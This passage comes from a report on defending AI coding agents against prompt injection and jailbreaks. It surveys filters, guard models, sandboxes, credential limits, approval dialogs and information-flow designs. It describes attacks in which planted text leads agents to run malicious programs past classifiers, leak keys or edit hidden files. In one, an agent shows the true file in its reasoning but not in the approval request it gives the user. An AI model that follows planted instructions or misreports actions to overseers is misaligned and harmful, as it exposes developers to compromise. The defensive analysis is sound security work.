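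Rules written for a single known type of attack reduced harmful operations to 14.5%, but a general coding agent can't know in advance which type it will meet. When requests used a rule-breaking persona, the general rules lost their advantage over other defences in preventing harmful operations. The rewritten requests weren't tailored to the rules, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more often.

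The rules rarely caused false refusals. On average, the models refused 0.14% of 731 legitimate task descriptions on safety grounds, though Wu and colleagues didn't check whether the agents could still complete the tasks. The harmful requests in RedCode also come from the user, so the result doesn't show that such rules protect against malicious material planted in a project. Zhu and colleagues found no clear benefit in that case.

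### Removing comments and checking requests

Liang and colleagues used the simplest filter for code, which deletes comments and docstrings (the descriptions at the top of Python functions) before the prompt reaches the model.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMimicry | 90% → 20% | 96% → 22% | 98% → 26% |
| CodeAttack | 36% → 8% | 62% → 2% | 44% → 0% |
| CodeChameleon | 94% → 34% | 48% → 40% | 80% → 58% |

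CodeMimicry relies heavily on comments to explain what the missing code should do. CodeChameleon stores its scrambled request in the program itself, so the filter weakened it much less on the Llama models. An attacker who knew about the filter could move more of the request into names and strings, but the researchers didn't test this.

They also didn't measure the harm to ordinary programming, which could be severe. Without the comment above `parse_date`, the model would have to guess the accepted formats from the function's name and the surrounding code.

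Removing HTML comments from GitHub issues is much less disruptive, because human readers never see the comments. It stopped every attack in the replay by Nakibly and Babo, although an attacker could respond by writing the instruction in plain view. The removal mainly affects projects whose agents leave each other hidden notes. Those notes are also a risk, because anyone who can comment can forge one. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a bypassed check.

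A guard model keeps the comments and classifies the request instead. With Llama Guard checking both the prompt and the answer, CodeMimicry still succeeded 76% to 92% of the time across targets. With a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict, it succeeded 84% to 100% of the time. This is unsurprising, since a language model writes CodeMimicry's programs and they look like normal code. With SelfDefend, the separate GPT-4o check from the same study, the attack succeeded only 4% to 14% of the time.

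Specialised guard models may be bad at judging code. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on material from eight fields. The code generation examples concerned insecure or biased programs rather than disguised requests, and the best model found 56.1% of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4 found 29.0% of them, but 75.9% of the unsafe examples about cybersecurity, such as malware and phishing. The older Llama Guard 2 did better on both, finding 36.0% and 86.2%.

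GPT-4o's greater skill with code probably explains much of SelfDefend's success. But the checker's false-alarm rate is unknown, and the attacker tried to deceive only the target. A second call to a large model also makes every request slower and more expensive.

### CodeSentinel's three layers

In *CodeSentinel*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a more selective filter for planted text. It parses a file into a syntax tree, picks out the comments, strings, names and blocks of code that might be decoys, and runs up to three checks on each. The filter removes or neutralises whatever it flags in the copy that the model reads, and leaves the project's own files unchanged.

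The first layer looks for known patterns, such as phrases that try to override instructions and invisible characters. It also scores code that stands out to a model but has little connection to the rest of the program:

$$R(n) = \mathrm{Sal}(n)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Reach}(n)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Sal}$ measures how much the piece $n$ stands out, and $\mathrm{Reach}$ measures how well the program's main logic connects to it. Both run from 0 to 1.

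The second layer uses a small local model to find improbable text. It gives each token a score of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the model's probability for that token given the text before it. A filter that averages these scores over a whole file can miss a short attack. Suppose four tokens in a 2,000-token file score 10 and the rest score 1. The file's average is 1.02, which looks normal. If the four tokens are in a 20-token comment, the comment's average is 2.8, and the average of its four highest scores is 10. CodeSentinel concentrates on the highest scores in each piece and also looks for sudden jumps and short runs of improbable tokens.

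Neither of these layers would catch a renamed variable that looks natural, like those in the XOXO attack. The third layer replaces one piece at a time with something neutral and measures how much the small model's prediction changes:

$$s_3(n) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi(X),\, \pi(X^{(n)})\big)$$

Here $\pi(X)$ is the prediction with the original prompt, and $\pi(X^{(n)})$ is the prediction with piece $n$ neutralised. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different.

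This third check measures only how much a comment influences the model's prediction, so it can't distinguish useful comments from malicious ones. For example, the developer wrote "Return None for anything else" to guide how the model completes `parse_date`, so replacing that comment should change the prediction.

Across six kinds of attack, CodeSentinel had an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the best of three earlier defences. If $P$ is the share of flagged pieces that really were planted and $R$ is the share of planted pieces that the filter found, then

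$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The score was 0.90 for INSEC's optimised comments and 0.80 for XOXO's renamed variables. Attack success rates fell from 27% to 8% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18% to 6% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini and from 24% to 8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

After cleaning, harmless code still compiled, but the share of problems solved on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, fell by 6.2 percentage points. On RepoBench, which tests completion within larger projects, exact matches fell by about a third, though the text remained very similar overall. Po-Han Cheng and colleagues attribute this to changes in surface wording. But an exact name can matter when a completion has to call an existing function.

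The researchers also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. Adding distracting pieces lowered its detection score from 0.82 to 0.74, and adjusting the surrounding code lowered it to 0.66. Planting several copies of the trigger lowered it to 0.62, because neutralising one copy had little effect while the others remained. The paper labels this score F1 in one place and AUROC in another, but 0.82 matches the AUROC it reports elsewhere. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted piece scores higher than a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. If the score is AUROC, repeating the trigger removed most of the filter's advantage over guessing.

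### When nearly every alarm is false

Even an accurate filter can be impractical when attacks are rare. In the GitHub census, about one item in 3.3 million contained a hidden attack. Suppose a filter catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. For each attack it finds, it will also flag about 33,000 harmless items:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 3{,}299{,}999}{1} \approx 33{,}000$$

People opened about 780,000 public issues and pull requests a day during the census. Running this filter on all of them would produce roughly 7,800 false alarms a day and catch about one attack every four days. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 3.3 million.

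If attackers targeted a project and one in 1,000 of its issues contained an attack, the same filter would raise only about ten false alarms for each real one, which a maintainer might accept.

Much also depends on what happens after an alarm. Nobody would review 33,000 harmless items to find one attack, but a filter that quietly removes suspicious text doesn't need a reviewer. It damages a few harmless items instead, which may be a reasonable trade for issues. It is harder to accept for source code, where a filter such as CodeSentinel makes many separate decisions about each file. If a file has 200 comments, strings and names, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

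$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

Rule files are a better place for a human check because a project has few of them and they change less often than code. One detector that Wang and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 34%. That would be too high for screening every issue on GitHub, but a developer could probably tolerate it when adding a new rule file.

### Showing the model a picture of the text

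Pictionary, the defence in *Render Before Reading*, turns untrusted text into an image before the model sees it, without trying to detect attacks. The system prompt and the user's request remain text. The defence relies on training, in which models that can read images learn to follow instructions mostly from text and to treat images mostly as things to describe.

Jie Zhang and colleagues gave six models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, one as text and one as an image. The models nearly always followed either instruction when they received it alone. When they received both, they followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the image, depending on the model.

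Showing untrusted text as images cut the success rate of the pooled adaptive attacks from 97.6% to 9.5% of tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 already resisted most of the attacks and improved by only two or three percentage points. The attacks still succeeded 97.8% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These results deserve more weight than those from a fixed test, because some of the attacks were designed for images.

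The researchers also compared Pictionary with three filters on documents containing planted instructions. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Pictionary cut the success rate to 3.6%, while DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove planted instructions, cut it to between 12.5% and 32.1%. With DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious documents, the rate was still 59% to 70%. PromptLocate, which deletes the suspected text, barely helped. The attacks in this comparison weren't tailored to any of the four defences.

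Code is difficult to present as images because a single wrong character can break an edit. The researchers asked three coding agents to fix 100 real GitHub issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with every tool result shown as an image. The table also gives the share of edits that failed because the agent's copy of the original text didn't match the file.

| Model | Issues fixed, text | Issues fixed, images | Failed edits, text | Failed edits, images | Added cost |
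|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 65% | 65% | 3.8% | 14.5% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 56% | 12.9% | 36.5% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 57% | 0.8% | 37.4% | 38% |

The agents could retry a failed edit, so the share of issues fixed fell less than one might expect from the edit failures. Some mistakes were tiny, such as reading the letter "l" in a variable name as the number 1.

A team could limit the damage by showing issues and web pages as images and leaving source code as text. The researchers didn't test this split, and it would leave the assistant unprotected against instructions planted in code comments. The defence also doesn't stop attacks that are already images, such as text in a screenshot.

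This protection may also weaken as models change. After the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions shown as images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Developers who train agents to operate a computer from screenshots may unintentionally weaken the same protection.

### Checks that could keep up with typing

An inline suggestion has to appear while the developer is typing, so an effective defence can still be too slow. None of these studies tested whether a defence meets an editor's time limit, but the number of extra model calls it needs is a rough guide to whether it might be fast enough.

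Safety training is attractive for inline completion because it adds no separate check when the tool is used. Training like CodeShield, which teaches the model to give a safe answer in code, is especially attractive. Searching for suspicious patterns also needs no model call, and CodeSentinel describes the delay from its first layer as negligible. But attackers can easily reword an instruction to avoid known patterns.

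CodeSentinel's second layer runs a small model on the text, which would take a lot of computation to repeat at every keystroke. An editor could instead run a version of this check in the background when a file opens or changes and store the result. The third layer is harder to run in advance because it measures how each piece affects the prediction at the cursor, so earlier results may no longer apply once the cursor moves or the developer types. The researchers found that this layer was the most accurate on its own, but also the slowest.

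Deleting comments is fast but particularly unsuitable for inline completion, because developers use comments to describe what they want. A tool could delete comments only from neighbouring files and keep those in the file being edited. That might block a request or instruction hidden in a comment in another open tab, but it would also remove some useful context and would not protect against XOXO's renamed variables.

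A GPT-4o check like SelfDefend's is probably too slow to run before every suggestion. It is better suited to chat assistants and coding agents, whose users already wait several seconds for an answer. Images are also a poor fit for inline completion, because the model needs the exact characters around the cursor.

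## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Training and filters make an assistant less likely to follow a planted instruction, but some attacks will still succeed. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the cloud security company Wiz, assumes that anyone who controls an agent's input will manage to inject instructions. On that assumption, defenders have to control whose text reaches the agent and limit the damage when an injection works.

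In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's guidance comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C advises designers to limit a system's actions with conventional software rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He also recommends logging enough to notice attempted attacks, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Conventional safeguards don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, if a machine has no passwords on it, an agent can't leak one from it, even if an attacker has deceived the agent.

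### Isolated execution

A sandbox is a restricted environment where a program can reach only certain files and services. It matters most when an agent runs something it shouldn't. Friendly Fire, an attack that Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute published in July 2026, is an example. They added a disguised malicious program to a copy of an open-source library, with documentation that presented the program as part of the project's normal security checks. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security.

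Both agents were in modes where a classifier approves commands that seem safe and refers the rest to a person. Both ran the malicious program without a person's approval. Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They repeated the attack many times but gave no success rate. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but still ran it.

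If the developer had run the review in a disposable container with no passwords, no network and only a copy of the library, the classifier could have made the same mistake with much less effect. The program could have falsified the review, but it couldn't have read the developer's other projects without first escaping the container.

Khlaaf and Milanov warn that sandbox escapes are possible, citing two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox. Their demonstration didn't include an escape, so an attacker would need a second flaw to get out of the sandbox. They advise against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach a sensitive environment. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagrees that the attack undermines AI's role in defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames the combination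 of untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process, with only a classifier to protect it. The two sides disagree largely about how far to trust a sandbox. Requiring a second flaw considerably improves security for most projects, but it may not be enough for a power station.

A sandbox also has to cover every tool the agent uses. Microsoft (2026) found a gap in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent on the machines that test and build a project. The action could run shell commands in a sandbox with secrets removed, but the file-reading tool ran outside it, in a process that held an Anthropic API key. Planted text led the agent to read the key and print it in an altered form, which GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets didn't recognise. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to sensitive system files on 5 May, in version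 2.1.128.

The agent's work also has to leave the sandbox to be useful. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) raises the problem of programs outside the sandbox that read the agent's output. If a deceived agent adds malicious code to the tests for `parse_date`, the sandbox protects the developer only until somebody runs those tests elsewhere, so someone still has to review the changes.

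Isolation also takes time. A project's tests may need a database, a private package or a physical device, and each one that a developer makes available is another thing a malicious program can reach.

### Network limits

Blocking network access can stop an attack that no inspection of the project would find. Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, 0DIN, demonstrated such an attack against Claude Code. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, the project contained ordinary-looking setup instructions and no malicious code. When a package failed on first use, the error message included an instruction to run a setup command. The agent ran the command, which fetched the attacker's code from the internet and executed it, giving the attacker a shell with the developer's privileges.

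The researchers told SecurityWeek that the harmful part was "three indirection steps away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated". A guard model that read the whole project would also have missed it, and the attacker could change the code at any time.

0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute, not only the text of the command. That would help with a script stored in the project. It is less reliable for code on a remote server, because the server could return one version for inspection and another for execution. Without a network connection, the command could not have retrieved the attacker's code. Blocking only web traffic might not have been enough, because the attacker had stored the code in a record of the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses.

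Most projects need some network access, if only to install packages. According to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex had four network settings in 2025: no access (the default), full access, a list of permitted sites chosen by the user, and a ready-made list for common dependencies.

A list of permitted sites blocks an attacker's own server but not an attacker's account on a permitted site. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes an attack on Claude Code in which researchers smuggled data out by encoding it in requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for many people. Public package indexes have a similar weakness, because an attacker can publish a package there and use a poisoned rule file to recommend it.

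### Narrow credentials for unattended agents

The Hugging Face attack was one of several that Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated against agents in automated build systems. These systems run tests and other jobs whenever someone changes a project or files an issue. They often hold passwords and access tokens for publishing software, and no one watches each command.

Meged attacked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through their own public repositories, using configurations the companies supplied or recommended. The table is based on Underhill's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026).

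| Agent | What the attack achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ran code and stole GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Several patches and a public vulnerability record |
| Gemini CLI | Got around command restrictions and stole credentials | Rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed which projects the tool trusts when unattended |
| Codex | Left instructions in a rule file for a later stage of the same job | Separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted |

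Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, so the vendors' fixes to their own projects didn't remove the risk in other projects.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged explains that prompt injection only delivered these attacks, and that the flaws were in the surrounding software. That software might approve a command because it looked safe, then publish the output by default. Either decision could be reasonable alone, but together they could leak a secret. Meged also says that each of Anthropic's patches closed the reported hole but showed where to look next, because it moved the boundary of what counted as safe.

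Narrow credentials limit the damage even from vulnerabilities nobody predicted. An agent that labels bug reports needs permission to read issues and change labels. If its token allows nothing else and expires when the job ends, a planted instruction can make the agent mislabel the reports about `parse_date` but can't make it publish a malicious release. Expiry alone offers less protection, because an automated attack can use a stolen token within seconds.

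Default permissions are often broader than a task requires. GMO Flatt Security notes that Claude Code's GitHub Action uses the token of Anthropic's GitHub app when a developer doesn't specify another, and describes that app's permissions as powerful. A developer who accepts the default for a labelling job may give the agent far more access than it needs.

Microsoft recommends a separate key for each environment and workflow, the fewest possible permissions, and alerts for unusual use. It also recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which no agent should have all three of these at once:

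- untrusted input, such as strangers' bug reports
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate externally.

The labelling agent reads strangers' text and changes labels, so under this rule it should have no access to secrets. But it needs a key to call its model and a token to change the labels. A developer can keep both in a separate program that makes only the permitted requests on the agent's behalf. The agent can still misuse those requests, but it can't leak the key or the token.

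Limiting each job to the permissions it needs takes maintenance. Somebody has to work out what those permissions are, and a job may fail when its needs change. It is easier to give every job one powerful token, but then a single compromised job can do a lot of damage.

### Settings that a project can't change

Some attacks run before the model has read anything. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) describes an attack that uses the helper programs that connect an assistant to tools such as a database or a code checker. A project can define these programs in its own settings, using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, a malicious project could start its own program as soon as the developer agreed to trust the folder. All four tools preselected "yes", so the developer only had to press Enter.

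The program ran outside any sandbox with all the developer's privileges. Safety training, a guard model or a better system prompt would have made no difference, because no model was involved in the decision to run it.

Gemini CLI listed the helper programs by name before asking the developer to trust the folder, and Cursor CLI warned about them in general terms. Claude Code and Copilot CLI didn't mention them. Earlier versions of Claude Code warned that project settings could run code and offered an option to trust the folder with the helpers turned off. Version 2.1 removed both the warning and the option.

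Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, reasoning that someone who trusts a folder has consented to its whole configuration. Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there but argues that the trust dialog doesn't tell developers what they are consenting to. Anthropic's argument also doesn't fit build systems well, because Claude Code's GitHub Action shows no dialog, and a stranger's proposed change could start a program without anyone's consent. Adversa AI advises against running the agent on such changes until someone has reviewed them.

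Developers can block the attack on their own machines without waiting for Anthropic. Claude Code's managed settings file, which is stored outside the project, overrides all other settings. It can turn off automatic approval of a project's helper programs or allow only named ones. An organisation can apply the same settings to every developer's computer. But Adversa AI has rarely seen anyone use managed settings securely, its chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

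Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes project settings in Claude Code and Codex that can change after a developer has trusted the project, without a new request for approval. An update could therefore make a harmless project dangerous. A tool could prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved settings and asking for approval again when the fingerprint changes.

The check has to apply to what the tool loads. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports a flaw called Plugin4Shell in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI handled plugins. Each tool could lock a plugin to a reviewed version but didn't verify that it had obtained that version. An attacker could substitute malicious code, and in Claude Code and Codex automatic updates could install it without user action.

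Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code with version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex with version 0.146.0. As of 18 September 2026, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

Protected settings are inconvenient for teams that share helper programs through their projects, because each developer or an administrator has to approve the programs separately. The settings also don't stop an agent from running malicious code it finds in an ordinary script, as in Friendly Fire.

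### Approval by a person

A person can catch harmful actions that a classifier would allow, but only if the approval request is accurate. Wiz's *GhostApproval* (July 2026) describes a flaw in six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. A malicious project contained a symbolic link, a file name that leads to a different file. The link looked like an ordinary project settings file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer.

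When a developer asked the assistant to set up the project, planted instructions told it to edit what looked like a settings file. In several of the products, the approval dialog showed only the file's harmless name. In Wiz's test, Claude Code identified the real file in its visible reasoning but not in its request for approval. A developer who approved the edit could unknowingly give an attacker lasting access to the computer.

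Windsurf and Amazon Q made the edit before the developer could respond, so their buttons could only undo it. Augment made the edit without asking at all.

Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed their products between 22 May and 5 June 2026. When Wiz published its findings on 8 July, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but had not announced a fix. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

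Anthropic rejected the report, as it had rejected TrustFall, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Wiz later found that recent versions of Claude Code did warn about such links. Anthropic replied that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. However, Wiz lists the newer version 2.1.42 as affected, and neither company explains the discrepancy. The warning may not have appeared in every situation.

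Wiz recommends that tools find the real destination before asking for approval, warn the developer when it is outside the project, and change nothing until the developer agrees. These checks need few resources and no language model, and they would have defeated the deception in GhostApproval.

Approval prompts wouldn't have helped much with Friendly Fire, where the command's name was accurate but the documentation falsely described the program as a security check. A developer who had just asked for a security check might well have approved it. Khlaaf and Milanov point out that people tend to trust automated recommendations and pay less attention after many similar requests.

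Every request for approval also interrupts the developer, which defeats much of the purpose of an agent. If the agent asks less often, the developer can give each request more attention, but someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval. Publishing a release and editing a file outside the project clearly do. Running the project's tests is harder to classify, because it is routine but can execute any code that a contributor has written.

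### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

Another approach is to design the agent so that text from outsiders can't determine what it does next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls to carry it out. The second reads untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call tools. Conventional software runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks each tool call against security rules.

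Suppose a developer asks an agent to collect the date formats requested in a bug report and send them to a colleague named Maria. The first model writes the program before anyone opens the report:

1. Read the report.
2. Extract the date formats.
3. Send them to Maria.

A hidden instruction in the report to send Maria's password to a stranger has no effect, because the program has no step that does this and the report cannot add one. The attacker can still corrupt the data, perhaps by getting "heron" onto the list of formats. If the recipient's address came from the report, the attacker could try to change that too, but a rule could require addresses to come from a trusted source.

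FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is more flexible because the model can plan as it goes. The system gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If a result $y$ depends on several inputs, the software combines their labels:

$$\ell(y) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

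The operator $\sqcup$ combines the inputs' labels into the least restrictive label that keeps every input's restrictions. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Before a sensitive tool call, FIDES checks whether untrusted data influenced the decision and whether the recipient may read the data being sent. To keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context, FIDES can store it in a variable that the model can pass along without reading. If the planning model needs information from the text, it can query a separate model that has no tools. Constrained decoding can restrict the answer to something like "yes" or "no", which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

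Both designs provide stronger guarantees than a detector can. If the rules are right and the software enforces them correctly, an attacker can't get a forbidden action by rewording the text. Forging role markers doesn't help either, because the labels come from software that tracks the data, not from the data's content.

These security guarantees reduce what the agent can do. With its guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and it needs more model calls. FIDES was also evaluated on AgentDojo, where an agent can plan the steps of many tasks before reading untrusted text.

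Programming is less predictable because an agent fixing `parse_date` has to read an error message, choose a file to open, and decide what to change from what it finds there. If outsiders contributed to the project, nearly everything that guides those decisions is untrusted. Strict rules would stop the agent or require constant approval, while rules that treated the whole project as trusted would let a planted comment influence the agent again. The designs are easier to apply to narrow jobs such as labelling issues, where a developer can list the permitted actions in advance.

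### Users who want the harmful text

All these controls protect a developer from an outsider, but they do little against a jailbreak, because the user controls the computer and approves the actions. If the user wants instructions for something dangerous, the harm is in the text. A sandbox doesn't prevent anyone from reading that text, and CaMeL would treat the harmful request as trusted.

Malicious programs are only a partial exception. A provider that hosts a coding agent can block it from attacking other computers, but the user can copy the finished program and run it elsewhere.

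The company that runs the model can still act on the account. It can look for patterns across sessions, limit the number of requests, suspend users, and require identification for sensitive work, as Anthropic does with its verification programme for Mythos. These measures help when no single prompt looks harmful. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. They split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and claimed to be doing defensive testing. Anthropic detected the activity, banned the accounts over about ten days and notified the affected organisations, but a few intrusions had already succeeded.

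Account measures are harder to apply when a coding assistant is built on another company's model, because the model provider may see only one large customer. OpenAI lets these customers attach a stable, anonymised identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole product.

Monitoring also affects legitimate users, because the company has to keep and examine records of private code, and a security researcher's account can closely resemble an attacker's. A banned user may open another account, and someone running an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't need an account.
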